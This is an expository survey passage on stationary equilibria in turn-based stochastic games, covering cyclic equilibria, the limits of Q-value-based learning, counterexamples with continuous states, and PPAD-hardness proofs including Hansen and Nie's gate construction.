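Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, work out a cycle for a game with strictly alternating moves. Apart from the scale of the rewards and a constant added to player 2's, it is the stopping game used earlier for average payoffs. For γ above 1/2 it has no pure stationary equilibrium. At γ = 2/3, the players can repeat these four rounds until someone stops:

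1. Player 1 would stop, and player 2 would pass.
2. Both would pass.
3. Player 1 would pass, and player 2 would stop.
4. Both would stop.

Only the player whose turn it is acts, so the other half of each line applies if play reaches that stage on the other player's turn.

Greenwald and colleagues left open whether every turn-based game has an exact pure cyclic equilibrium. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) had already described a three-player game in which every equilibrium is cyclic. Their game has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one, which is possible only without discounting.

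### How common these games are

To test whether the two-state game is unusual, Zinkevich and colleagues generated random turn-based games with two to five states and two to ten actions per state. They drew each reward from the integers from 0 to 99, let each action lead to one randomly chosen state, and set γ to 0.75. For each combination of number of states and number of actions, they generated 1,000 games and ran value iteration for 1,000 steps on each.

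In most games, the values converged to those of a stationary equilibrium. Of the games in which they didn't, 48% had no pure stationary equilibrium. Such games made up as much as 5% of all games in some settings. The remaining failures had a pure stationary equilibrium, but value iteration didn't find it, so cycling doesn't prove that the players need to randomize. In 99.99% of all games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 rounds, counting a stationary equilibrium as a cycle of one.

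The paper also reports tests on games with simultaneous moves. With ten states and three actions per player, eight versions of value iteration all failed to find a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games. The version that chooses the highest total payoff found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99%, although playing it may require a referee who gives the players coordinated advice.

These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the games. Rewards in real games have more structure than random ones, and the two-state example shows that the discount factor can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. But similar cycles do appear in economic models, such as Wallner's price game.

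### Why action values are not enough

Many learning methods, including Klein's Q-learning programs, estimate the action values Q_i(s,a) and then derive a strategy from them. This works for a single player, who can choose any action with the highest Q value, but not in the two-state game.

At the mixed equilibrium, the Q values are as follows:

| Action | Player 1's Q value | Player 2's Q value |
|---|---|---|
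| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Now suppose that player 1 receives 1 more whenever player 1 sends or player 2 keeps. For player 1 to remain indifferent, state 2 must be worth 4 to player 1 instead of 16/3, because sending now gives an immediate reward of 1. Player 2 must therefore send more often, with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. Yet every entry in the table stays the same. For example, player 1's Q value for sending is now 1 + (3/4) × 4 = 4, as before.

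Greenwald and colleagues describe an infinite family of such games. For an extra reward x between −1 and 7/4, player 2 sends with probability 5/12 + x/3, and the Q values don't depend on x. Zinkevich and colleagues prove more generally that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same equilibrium Q values but a different stationary equilibrium and different state values. A method that derives its strategy from Q values alone produces the same strategy in both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them. This applies to the methods that Hu and Wellman, among others, had proposed for general-sum games, even if they learn every Q value perfectly.

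The table shows that player 2 is indifferent, but not how player 2 should mix. The mix depends on the value state 2 must have for player 1, which a table of Q values doesn't include. In the original game this value is 16/3, so 7(1−q) + 3q = 16/3 and q = 5/12.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggested that storing state values alongside Q values might solve the problem, but didn't pursue the idea. It works in principle for any two-player turn-based game, because one can recover the players' probabilities from the state values of an equilibrium, as in Hansen and Nie's fixed-point proof. However, one still has to find those state values, and ordinary value iteration doesn't converge to them here.

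The theorem rules out deriving a stationary equilibrium from Q values alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes more broadly, from the theorem and later results on computational difficulty, that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum games with several states. This goes too far, because dynamic programming includes backward induction as well as value iteration. Backward induction solves the two-state game for any number of rounds, and its moves in reverse order give an exact equilibrium of the endless game.

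### Learning to mix

In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020) tried a different approach, no-regret learning, on the two-state game. A no-regret method adjusts the probabilities of a player's actions so that, in the long run, the player could not have earned noticeably more on average by always playing one action. Kash and colleagues run a separate copy of such a method in each state, with the current Q values as its rewards. The method also keeps a running record of past results, so its strategy depends on more than the latest Q values, and the theorem therefore doesn't rule out success.

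They compared six no-regret methods. With two of them, player 1's probability of sending converged to the equilibrium value of 2/3. One was a new variant of regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past. The other was a version of multiplicative weights that gives extra weight to the most recent result. The standard theory recommends counting that result twice, but the strategy settled only when it was counted three or more times.

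With the other four methods, the players' strategies kept cycling. Player 1's average probability of sending settled, but not at 2/3. The average Q values still approached their equilibrium values with all six methods, so these four learned the correct Q values without learning the equilibrium strategy, as the theorem allows.

The evidence comes only from simulations of one NoSDE game, and Kash and colleagues have no convergence proof for such games. Their programs also had access to the rules and to each other's current strategies, which makes the problem easier than learning from experience alone.

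### Why randomize when everything is visible?

The mixed equilibrium of the two-state game looks implausible as a description of behaviour. Unlike in poker, the players have no hidden information to protect by randomizing. Each player is also indifferent between keeping and sending, so player 1 has no reason to send with probability 2/3 rather than some other probability.

Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, answer this objection by extending John Harsanyi's 1973 argument about one-shot games. They add small, private shocks to the payoffs, of the same kind used to defend Markov strategies in games with limited memory. The player on the move then almost always strictly prefers one action, but the other player can't see the shock and can only predict how often each action will occur.

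For example, the mover's reward for sending might include an extra random amount, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 each round. In equilibrium, player 1 sends when the amount is above about −0.033, and player 2 sends when it is above about 0.020. To their opponents, player 1 appears to send with probability 0.665 and player 2 with probability 0.400. If the amounts lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the probabilities are 0.667 and 0.415, close to the mixed equilibrium's 2/3 and 5/12. The mixed equilibrium therefore describes what each player expects of the other, even though neither randomizes.

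Doraszelski and Escobar prove that this works for every regular equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if small changes in the strategies violate a linear approximation of the equilibrium conditions. The equilibrium of the two-state game is regular because a small change in q changes player 1's preference between the two actions, and a small change in p changes player 2's, so the two indifference conditions determine both probabilities. A regular equilibrium also changes only slightly when the rewards change slightly, which is useful to economists who have to estimate rewards from data.

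For any given states, actions and transition probabilities, all stationary equilibria are regular for almost all rewards, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would produce an exception with probability zero. But the rewards in economic models aren't drawn at random. In Maskin and Tirole's duopolies, for instance, a given pair of prices yields the same profits whichever firm moved last, a condition that randomly drawn rewards would almost never satisfy. Doraszelski and Escobar mention a 1998 alternating-move model in which players randomize after a deviation and small private shocks can't explain the randomness. They conjecture that such cases are exceptional.

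The argument is also no reason to prefer the mixed equilibrium to the five-stage cycle. Every choice in the cycle is strictly better than the alternative, so small enough shocks leave the cycle intact. Which one describes the players better depends on whether they agree on the current stage of the cycle and expect each other to follow it.

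## 2013 onwards: games with infinitely many states or actions

The 1964 proofs guarantee a stationary equilibrium when a game has finitely many states. But when two firms take turns choosing quantities or prices, the state is the rival's last choice, so if firms can choose any value in some range, the game has infinitely many states. Maskin and Tirole found a stationary equilibrium of their quantity game by calculating it directly, which does not show whether similar games have one.

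In the 1970s, several authors extended the existence theorem to countably many states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The states can also form a continuum, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1. Page (2016), in *Stationary Markov Equilibria for Approximable Discounted Stochastic Games*, dates the question of whether a stationary equilibrium always exists in this case to a 1976 paper by Himmelberg, Parthasarathy, Raghavan and Van Vleck. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, answered it with a discounted game that has no stationary equilibrium, even though its players take turns.

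### Where the finite proof breaks down

With finitely many states, a stationary strategy is a finite list of probabilities, so any sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges in every state. This can fail with a continuum of states. For example, if the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, the nth strategy could divide them into 2^n equal intervals and alternate between choosing A and B from one interval to the next. As n grows, the choice in almost every state keeps switching, and only the averages over intervals of states converge. The natural limit is to choose A and B with equal probability in every state.

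Suppose two players move simultaneously, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If both use the strategy with strips, they match in every state, however narrow the strips are. In the limit, they randomize independently and match half the time, so their payoffs drop from 1 to 1/2. Page gives a similar example with payoffs of 3/2 in half the strips and 1/2 in the others. The limit of these payoffs is 1 everywhere, which may not be an equilibrium payoff in any state.

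With infinitely many actions, the best attainable payoff can also jump in the limit. Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, give an example in which one player picks a whole number. Zero always yields 1/2. In version m of the problem, any number i above m yields m/i, and the numbers from 1 to m yield 0. The best choice is m+1, which yields almost 1 when m is large. But every fixed positive number yields 0 once m has reached it, so in the limit the best choice is zero, which yields only 1/2.

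Mertens and Parthasarathy exclude such jumps by assuming norm continuity. This means that as two actions get closer, the largest difference between their probabilities of leading to any given set of next states shrinks to zero. The condition always holds if there are finitely many actions. It fails in a duopoly where the chosen quantity becomes the next state, because quantities of 0.500 and 0.501 lead with certainty to different states.

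### A turn-based game with no stationary equilibrium

In Levy's game, the players move in a fixed cycle, and the state includes an infinite sequence of pluses and minuses, like a record of coin tosses. The player on the move chooses L or R. If play continues, the sequence loses its first symbol and the next player moves. The first symbol determines the rewards:

| First symbol | Action | Mover receives | Previous mover receives | What follows |
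|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | L | 0 | 1/γ | play continues |
| + | R | 0.3 | 0 | the game ends |
| − | L | 0.7 | 1/γ | the game ends |
| − | R | 0 | 0 | play continues |

A reward of 1/γ in the next round is worth 1 now, so continuing is worth 1 if the next player chooses L and 0 if they choose R. The alternative is worth 0.3 after a plus and 0.7 after a minus, so the mover wants to match the next player's action after a plus and choose the opposite action after a minus. The cycle has enough players that the effect of a player's own next turn is negligible.

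Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists. If the next player's action is certain, the current player also has a single best action. If the next player mixes, there are two possible previous states, one with an extra plus in front and one with an extra minus. The mover in the plus state strictly prefers L if the next player chooses L with probability above 0.3, and the mover in the minus state strictly prefers L if that probability is below 0.7. At least one of these conditions always holds, so players mix in at most one of the two previous states. Let x be the share of all states in which the mover mixes. Each mixing state leads to another mixing state, and players mix in at most half of the states that lead there. Hence x is at most x/2, so x = 0.

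Players would therefore use a pure action in almost every state, and changing any one symbol in the sequence would reverse that action. Changing the first symbol turns every sequence where players use L into one where they use R, so they must use each action for half of all sequences. But swapping two symbols changes the symbols at either two positions or none, which leaves the action the same. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, a property of coin-toss sequences that no such swap affects has probability 0 or 1, so players cannot use L with probability 1/2.

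Levy also proves that the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, and that this remains true if the rewards, probabilities or discount factors change slightly. The game also has no Markov perfect equilibrium in which strategies can depend on the round number, whereas every turn-based game with finitely many states and actions has one.

An equilibrium exists if players remember how play began. They plan for the first mover to play L. After a plus, the next planned action is the same as the last planned action, and after a minus it is the opposite, even if the last player departed from the plan. Each player then does best to follow the plan. The planned action depends only on the number of minuses so far. A stationary strategy would have to depend in the same way on the infinitely many minuses still to come.

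The construction needs more players as γ rises, 8 at γ = 0.5 and 58 at γ = 0.9, but two are enough when γ is below 1/41. Adding an even number of one-action rounds after each choice extends the two-player version to higher discount factors. With γ = 0.9 and 36 such rounds, choices are 37 rounds apart, and the effective discount factor between them is about 0.02. So for every positive γ, some two-player game with strictly alternating moves has no stationary equilibrium.

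### Equilibria that depend on history

Mertens and Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists under norm continuity if strategies may depend on history. Levy's game satisfies norm continuity because each player has only two actions.

The proof starts with all conceivable payoffs in every state. It keeps those that an equilibrium in the current period can produce when the next period's payoffs come from the same collection, then repeats this step. Some payoffs survive every repetition, and an equilibrium can produce each of them using next-period payoffs that also survive. The players' strategies depend on the current state and on the payoffs they now expect from the rest of the game. These expected payoffs can differ between two visits to the same state because they depend on earlier play.

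### A counterexample with random transitions

Levy's game relies on each state determining exactly which state can come next. Many economic models instead assume absolutely continuous transitions, which means that any set of states with probability zero under one fixed distribution also has probability zero of coming next, whatever the players do. Under this assumption, games with finitely many actions always have stationary ε-equilibria.

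Levy had proposed a second example to show that exact stationary equilibria may still not exist, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, replaced it with a game in which eight players move simultaneously and no stationary equilibrium exists for any γ above zero.

The state is a number t between 0 and 1, and play either jumps to a random point between t and 1 or ends. Players A and B play a game with many equilibria, and the payoffs of players C and D depend on which equilibrium is played. Across these equilibria, the payoff pairs of C and D trace three sides of a square around (0,0), so C and D never both get zero. The other players' choices push the current payoffs of C and D in the opposite direction to their expected future payoffs. As t rises, those expected future payoffs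 would therefore have to move further from zero, but they must be zero at t = 1, where the game is over.

This construction depends on simultaneous moves. If one player chose for both A and B, that player could mix between any two of the best choices. The possible payoff pairs would then fill the square, including its centre, and there would be no contradiction.

### Signals and noise

When players move simultaneously, a public random signal makes every average of equilibrium payoffs possible, as mixing does for a single player, so the fixed-point theorem applies again. Nowak and Raghavan (1992), in *Existence of stationary correlated equilibria with symmetric information for discounted stochastic games*, prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if everyone sees such a signal before acting, provided rewards and transition densities vary continuously with actions. In the matching game, both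 players can choose A after heads and B after tails, so they always match even though each choice has probability 1/2.

Noise in the state can replace the signal. Duggan's *Noisy Stochastic Games* (2012) proves that an equilibrium exists when part of the state is random, takes no single value with positive probability, and doesn't depend directly on the previous state or actions. This noise may also affect rewards, as a random change in demand would.

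For example, suppose the player on the move in the keep-or-send game of 2005 sees a new random number between 0 and 1 before choosing. Player 1 can send the turn if the number is below 2/3, and player 2 can send it if the number is below 5/12. Both strategies are pure and stationary, but they give the same probabilities of sending the turn as the mixed equilibrium.

*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun) gives a more general condition, which allows the distribution of the noise to depend on a finite part of the previous state and actions. Roughly, the state must always contain some detail that the history-dependent part of the transition probabilities does not depend on. Players can then use one equilibrium for some values of this detail and another for the rest. Only the average payoff matters in the previous round, so the detail has the same effect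 as a public signal.

### When players never need to mix

*Equilibrium Analysis of Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Escobar, 2011) proves that a pure stationary equilibrium also exists in games with compact action sets and countably many states, given suitable continuity, if the average of any two of a player's best actions is also a best action. This condition must hold for any actions of the other players and any values of the next states.

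A firm with a strictly concave profit function has only one best quantity for the current round. But if its choice also affects future demand, two very different quantities could be equally good overall. Escobar rules this out with an upper limit on the discount factor γ. In one example, two firms choose quantities simultaneously, and the chance of higher demand in the next round grows with the square of their total output. If the highest level of demand is twice the lowest, γ of at most 4/5 is enough. Higher values may also work, since the condition is only sufficient.

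Escobar includes alternating-move games by treating time as part of the state. But the theorem requires countably many states, so it doesn't cover duopolies in which the state is a rival's price or quantity chosen from a continuous range.

### One player at a time

Chakrabarti (2019), in *Markovian Dynamics in Asynchronous Stochastic Models*, studies games in which only one player acts in each round. States and actions may be infinite, and the rules may change from round to round. If the game has a last round, a pure Markov perfect equilibrium exists. The proof uses backward induction, but with a continuum of states it also has to show that the last player's best choices can form a strategy with well-defined expected payoffs. For earlier rounds, it has to show that each player has a best action even though later choices may change discontinuously with the state.

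For example, suppose player 1 picks a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 sees it and chooses A, which gives player 1 a payoff equal to that number, or B, which gives player 1 a payoff of zero. Player 2 prefers A below 1/2 and B above it. If player 2 chooses B at exactly 1/2, player 1 has no best choice, because for any number below 1/2 there is a larger one that is still below 1/2. Now add a random error, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, to player 1's number before player 2 sees it. Player 1's expected payoff then varies continuously with the number picked, and 0.4 is the best choice whichever action player 2 chooses at exactly 1/2. Chakrabarti's condition generalizes this by requiring the probability of every set of next states to vary continuously with the action.

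For the infinite-horizon game, Chakrabarti assumes absolutely continuous transitions and norm continuity, and proves that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists, though it may be mixed. The proof considers the payoffs that remain possible as the last round moves further away, much as Mertens and Parthasarathy do, but here the players don't need to remember the past. A player who is indifferent between several actions can mix them in any proportions, which produces every weighted average of the payoffs that those actions give to all the players.

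The equilibrium may have to be mixed because the best action in a given state can keep changing as the horizon gets longer. With finitely many states and actions, there is a sequence of increasingly long horizons along which the choice in every state eventually stops changing, and these final choices form a pure equilibrium. With a continuum of states, the choices may converge only on average, as in the example with strips.

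Chakrabarti also shows that a stationary equilibrium exists if finitely many players move in a fixed cycle. For two players, Chakrabarti looks for value functions u and v, where u supports v in player 1's rounds and v supports u in player 2's. The proof combines the two steps into one map and assumes that this map sends each u to a convex set. The combined map may not do this, even though each step sends every function to a convex set. The result still holds, because the fixed-point theorem can be applied to the pair (u, v) instead.

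The players don't have to move in a fixed cycle either. In any turn-based game that meets the two assumptions, the mover's own randomization can replace Nowak and Raghavan's public signal, so strategies need to depend only on the state, which determines who moves.

Chakrabarti suggests that the known counterexamples don't directly apply when one player moves at a time. This is true of Levy and McLennan's game, but in Levy's earlier game one player moves each round, in a fixed cycle. The earlier game doesn't contradict the theorem, because its transitions are not absolutely continuous.

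Under He and Sun's condition, Chakrabarti also proves that the infinite-horizon game has a pure equilibrium, and a pure stationary one if the players move in a fixed cycle. One application is a natural resource that several users harvest in turn. The stock regrows by a random amount between harvests, so the players don't need mixed strategies.

### Duopolies with continuous choices

None of these existence theorems for stationary equilibria covers Maskin and Tirole's duopolies when firms can choose any price or quantity in a range. The next state is exactly what the moving firm chose, which violates both of Chakrabarti's assumptions. In the price game, profits also jump when one firm undercuts the other. Chakrabarti therefore studies a version in which a firm's choice has a random effect on demand. Another version, by He and Sun, adds demand shocks but keeps the number of possible prices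 finite.

In the quantity game, a stationary equilibrium exists if each firm's output has a small random error, because nearby targets then give overlapping distributions of output. If the error is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, for example, the distributions for two targets that differ by 0.001 overlap by 95%. An equilibrium also exists for any smaller error above zero. But as the error shrinks to zero, the overlap between any two different fixed targets disappears, so a limit of these equilibria need not be an equilibrium of the game without errors.

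If profits vary continuously with the firms' choices and chance plays no role, earlier theorems guarantee a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, but its strategies may depend on the whole history. Levy's game shows that alternating moves alone don't guarantee a stationary equilibrium. But that game uses infinite sequences of symbols, which makes it very different from a market in which the state is just a rival's last quantity. It remains unsettled whether every such duopoly with continuous profits has a stationary equilibrium. Chakrabarti's results also don't settle whether an infinite-horizon game with a continuum of states and one mover per round always has a pure Markov equilibrium without He and Sun's condition.

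## 2022 to 2026: how hard it is to compute a stationary equilibrium

The theorem of 1964 guarantees a stationary equilibrium in any discounted game with finitely many states and actions, and the one-step test quickly checks any proposed one. But work from 2022 onwards showed that there is probably no fast general method for finding one, even for two players who take turns with γ = 1/2. At that discount factor, however, strategy iteration solves zero-sum games in polynomial time.

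### Problems that always have a solution

Many of the best-known hard problems in computer science involve deciding whether a solution exists. A stationary equilibrium always exists, so to measure how hard it is to find one, researchers use PPAD, a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

The problem that defines the class is End of the Line. Suppose each node in a finite network has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, and we are given a node with an arrow out but none in. The path from that node can't return to a node it has already visited, because the starting node has no arrow in and every other node has at most one. The path must therefore stop, and the task is to find its last node or either end of any other path. A short program gives the neighbours of any node. But if each node's name has 100 binary digits, there may be 2^100 nodes, and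 following the path could take almost as many steps.

A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-hard if one can translate every problem in PPAD into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows such an algorithm. A problem with both properties is PPAD-complete. Two examples are finding approximate fixed points of continuous maps, as in Brouwer's theorem, and finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game between two players. Two teams proved the result for two-player games in papers published in 2009.

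This difficulty also applies to stochastic games with simultaneous moves, since a one-shot game played repeatedly is a stochastic game with one state. The argument fails for turn-based games, because with a single state only one player has a choice, and that player takes the action that gives them the highest reward.

### One player for every state

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is in PPAD, with or without simultaneous moves. The result holds even when 1/ε and 1/(1−γ) grow polynomially with the size of the game. Deng and colleagues had already announced this result, but Jin and colleagues could not verify one step in the 2021 version of that work and gave two proofs of their own.

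Both proofs use maps like the one Nash used for one-shot games. The hard part is showing that an approximate fixed point is also an approximate equilibrium. This is easier in a one-shot game, where a player's payoff is linear in that player's own action probabilities. Payoffs in stochastic games lack this linearity, but Jin and colleagues found a property that can replace it. If a player gradually shifts probability from one action to another in a single state, the player's payoff moves in only one direction, and after a fraction θ of the shift it has made between (1−γ)θ and θ/(1−γ) of its total change.

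In the partners' game with γ = 0.9, for example, suppose partner 2 always keeps the project. As partner 1's probability of keeping it rises from 0 to 1, the project's value to partner 1 rises from 1 to 3 without ever falling. At a probability of 1/2, the value is about 1.32, only 16% of the way from 1 to 3.

This can fail if the player changes strategy in several states at once. Jin and colleagues therefore replace each player with a team of one member per state, all with the original player's rewards. By the one-step test, an equilibrium among the members is also an equilibrium of the original game.

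They then proved that computing a stationary equilibrium of a turn-based game is PPAD-hard for every fixed discount factor γ of at least 1/2, even if the equilibrium only has to be accurate to within some fixed ε above zero. The proof uses games with as many players as states, in which each player receives non-zero rewards in at most four states.

Some turn-based games are easier. Suppose that each player owns one state and receives rewards only there, and that all rewards are positive. A player's payoff from their own state is then the reward there times the expected discounted number of visits. That number is a fraction E_i/D, where D is the determinant of I − γP and so is the same for everyone, and E_i doesn't depend on player i's own strategy. If player i changes strategy, the logarithm of player i's payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as the logarithm of

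(r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n)/D,

where r_j is player j's expected reward in their own state. Whenever any player improves their own payoff, this one quantity rises, so a series of improvements can never return to its starting point. It must end in a pure stationary equilibrium. Jin and colleagues show that a version of this process finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of actions, 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε. It also works if all rewards are negative.

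The keep-or-send game of 2005 doesn't meet the condition, because player 1 receives 3 when player 2 keeps the turn. If rewards are local but some are positive and others negative, a pure stationary equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Jin and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a mixed stationary equilibrium.

### Two players, and why a mediator doesn't help

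In the same year, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that, for some fixed ε, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium of a turn-based game with γ = 1/2 is PPAD-hard even when there are only two players.

Both teams start from a network of arithmetic and logical gates, which may contain loops, and build a small piece of the game for each gate. With only two players, different gates may require conflicting rewards for the same player in the same state. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this by first rewriting the network so that they can divide its gates between the players without a conflict.

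They were mainly interested in a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. In each state, a mediator draws a recommended action for every player from a fixed joint distribution, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendations altogether and using a strategy of their own. In one-shot games, these equilibria are much easier to find than ordinary ones, because a linear program finds one in polynomial time.

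In a turn-based game, however, only the action of the player who owns the state has any effect, so that player could draw it with the same probabilities without the mediator. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a turn-based game therefore gives an ordinary stationary equilibrium, so it is just as hard to find as an ordinary one. Since turn-based games are a special case of stochastic games, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also hard for stochastic games in general.

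Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether this hardness depends on players taking turns to control the state. They studied games in which one player controls every transition but both affect the rewards. A mediator can achieve more in these games than independent players can, but finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete. The problem becomes easy if the players can instead use one shared random draw before play to select a complete stationary strategy for each of them.

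These hardness results require the equilibrium condition to hold from every state. If it only has to hold on average over the starting states, players can play badly in a few rarely visited states with little effect on the average. For this weaker condition, Daskalakis and colleagues could prove hardness only for an ε that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states. For a fixed ε, they had to assume the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which is that satisfying even all but a small fixed fraction of the gates in a network is PPAD-hard. OpenAI has since announced a proof, according to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which still treats the conjecture as an assumption. The fraction does have to be small, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which certain versions of the problem can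 be solved in polynomial time.

### Solving for values instead of probabilities

Hansen and Nie proved in October 2025 that finding even an exact stationary equilibrium is in PPAD when two players take turns. Together with the hardness result, this makes the problem PPAD-complete. It also follows that a game whose rewards, probabilities and discount factor are rational has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities.

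Like their existence proof, this one searches for the values of an equilibrium and leaves the probabilities until the end. This makes it easy to see why a rational equilibrium exists. For each state, choose two of the owner's actions, a and b, which may be the same. Then require that

- a and b are worth the same to the owner, and no other action is worth more;
- the owner's value of the state equals what a and b are worth; and
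- the other player's value is at least what a would give that player and at most what b would.

Each condition is a linear equation or inequality in the values, because γ, the rewards and the transition probabilities are known numbers. Since an equilibrium exists, the conditions have a solution for at least one choice of the pairs. If a system of linear conditions with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a rational one. The owner then mixes a and b in the proportion that gives the other player the value in that solution, so no owner needs to mix more than two actions.

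This also gives an algorithm, but it is practical only for small games. A state with two actions has four possible pairs (a,b), so the keep-or-send game requires solving at most 16 linear programs. A game with ten such states could require more than a million.

Hansen and Nie prove membership in PPAD with a theorem of Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis. A problem is in PPAD if one can write it as finding a fixed point of a map built only from addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by rational constants. Takahashi's map from 1964 doesn't qualify, because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. Working with values alone removes these products.

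One obstacle remains, because the other player's value must jump when the owner's better action changes from a to b, and the permitted operations are all continuous. Hansen and Nie therefore add an unknown z for the other player's value. The map moves z towards the value that a gives the other player if a is better for the owner, towards the value that b gives if b is better, and leaves z unchanged in a tie. At a fixed point, z therefore equals the value from the better action, or any value between the two if there is a tie. For states with more than two actions, the map makes these comparisons one after another.

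The proof also shows that Lemke's algorithm, a 1965 method that moves step by step along a path of partial solutions, could in principle find an equilibrium. Hansen and Nie leave open whether a version of it would work well in practice, and nobody appears to have published one as of late 2026.

### A NOT gate made of two players

Hansen and Nie also gave a simpler proof of hardness for any ε below (3−2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and payoffs are multiplied by 1−γ. The games in this proof have only two actions in each state, γ is 1/2, and the players strictly alternate.

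The proof starts from a problem called Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A circuit has nodes, each of which must receive the value 0, 1 or "undecided", and three kinds of gate:

- NOT turns an input of 0 into 1 and an input of 1 into 0.
- OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. Both outputs copy the input if it is 0 or 1. If it is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

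In other cases, a NOT or OR gate accepts any output. The problem is PPAD-complete when both PURIFY gates and loops are allowed, even if the nodes can be divided into two groups so that every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Without PURIFY gates, leaving every node undecided would solve the problem, and without loops, one could easily solve it by working through the gates in order.

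In the game, each node is a state, and each player owns one of the two groups of nodes. The owner of a state chooses action 0 or action 1. A node has the value 0 if its owner chooses action 1 with probability at most 0.049, and the value 1 if that probability is at least 0.931. Otherwise it is undecided. Owners receive nothing in their own states, but action 1 gives the other player a reward of 1.

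Consider the case of a NOT gate whose output state belongs to player 1 and whose input state belongs to player 2. In the output state, action 0 leads to the input state. Action 1 leads to an auxiliary state of player 2, which pays player 1 a fixed reward, say 0.65, and nobody earns anything afterwards. If we count rewards in the next round in full, going to the input state is worth p to player 1 in that round, where p is the probability that player 2 chooses action 1 there. Player 1 can earn more only three, five, seven and so on rounds ahead, which adds at most 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3.

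If the input is 0, going there is therefore worth at most 0.049 + 0.333 = 0.382. This is less than 0.65, so player 1 prefers action 1. If the input is 1, going there is worth at least 0.931, so player 1 prefers action 0. Player 1's preferred action thus makes the output the opposite of the input.

The gate still works when the strategies contain small errors. Suppose the input is 0 but player 1 chooses action 1 with probability below 0.931. Player 1 then takes the wrong action with probability above 0.069, and each wrong choice lowers player 1's payoff by at least 0.65 − 0.382 = 0.268 in these units, or 0.067 on Hansen and Nie's scale. Player 1 could gain more than 0.0046 by switching, so the strategies are not an ε-equilibrium for the values of ε in the theorem.

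The other gates work in the same way, with different rewards in the auxiliary states. The rewards in this table work for ε = 0.0005:

| Output state | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to | Auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input | the auxiliary state | 0.65 |
| OR | the auxiliary state | either input, with equal chance | 0.43 |
| PURIFY, first output | the auxiliary state | the input | 0.88 |
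| PURIFY, second output | the auxiliary state | the input | 0.44 |

The two outputs of a PURIFY gate compare the input p to different thresholds. The first output is certain to be 0 if p is below about 0.49, and the second is certain to be 1 if p is above that, so at least one output is always certain.

The OR gate keeps ε so small. If both inputs are 0, action 1 is worth at most 0.382, and if exactly one input is 1, it may be worth only 0.931/2, or about 0.465. The auxiliary reward has to lie between these values, far enough from both that a wrong choice noticeably lowers the player's payoff. No one knows how hard the problem is for larger errors, such as 1% of the payoff range.

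The proof uses γ = 1/2, but the problem is still hard when players are more patient. With γ = 0.9, one can follow every choice with six rounds in which the mover has only one action. Choices are then seven rounds apart, so the effective discount factor is 0.9^7, or about 0.48, and the players still alternate. The same gates work, but ε falls to about 0.0001. They also work for any fixed γ between 0 and 1/2, where later rewards interfere less, though ε shrinks as γ approaches zero.

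### How a clock removes the difficulty

If strategies may depend on the round number, backward induction quickly finds an ε-equilibrium of any of these games for a fixed γ. Finding a stationary equilibrium is hard because players must behave the same way on every visit to a state.

The keep-or-send game is a small example of this. Player 2 wants to match player 1's choice, like a gate that copies its input, and player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, like a NOT gate. No assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies both gates, so with γ = 3/4 both players mix in the stationary equilibrium. They don't need to mix if their strategies can depend on a clock. In the five-stage cycle, each choice only has to be right given what the players will do in later stages, so the choices can change from stage to stage.

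A game built from a large circuit has many overlapping loops of choices that depend on each other, and a stationary equilibrium has to satisfy all of them with a single set of probabilities. Backward induction involves no such loops, because the choices in round 7 depend on those in later rounds, which don't depend on round 7.

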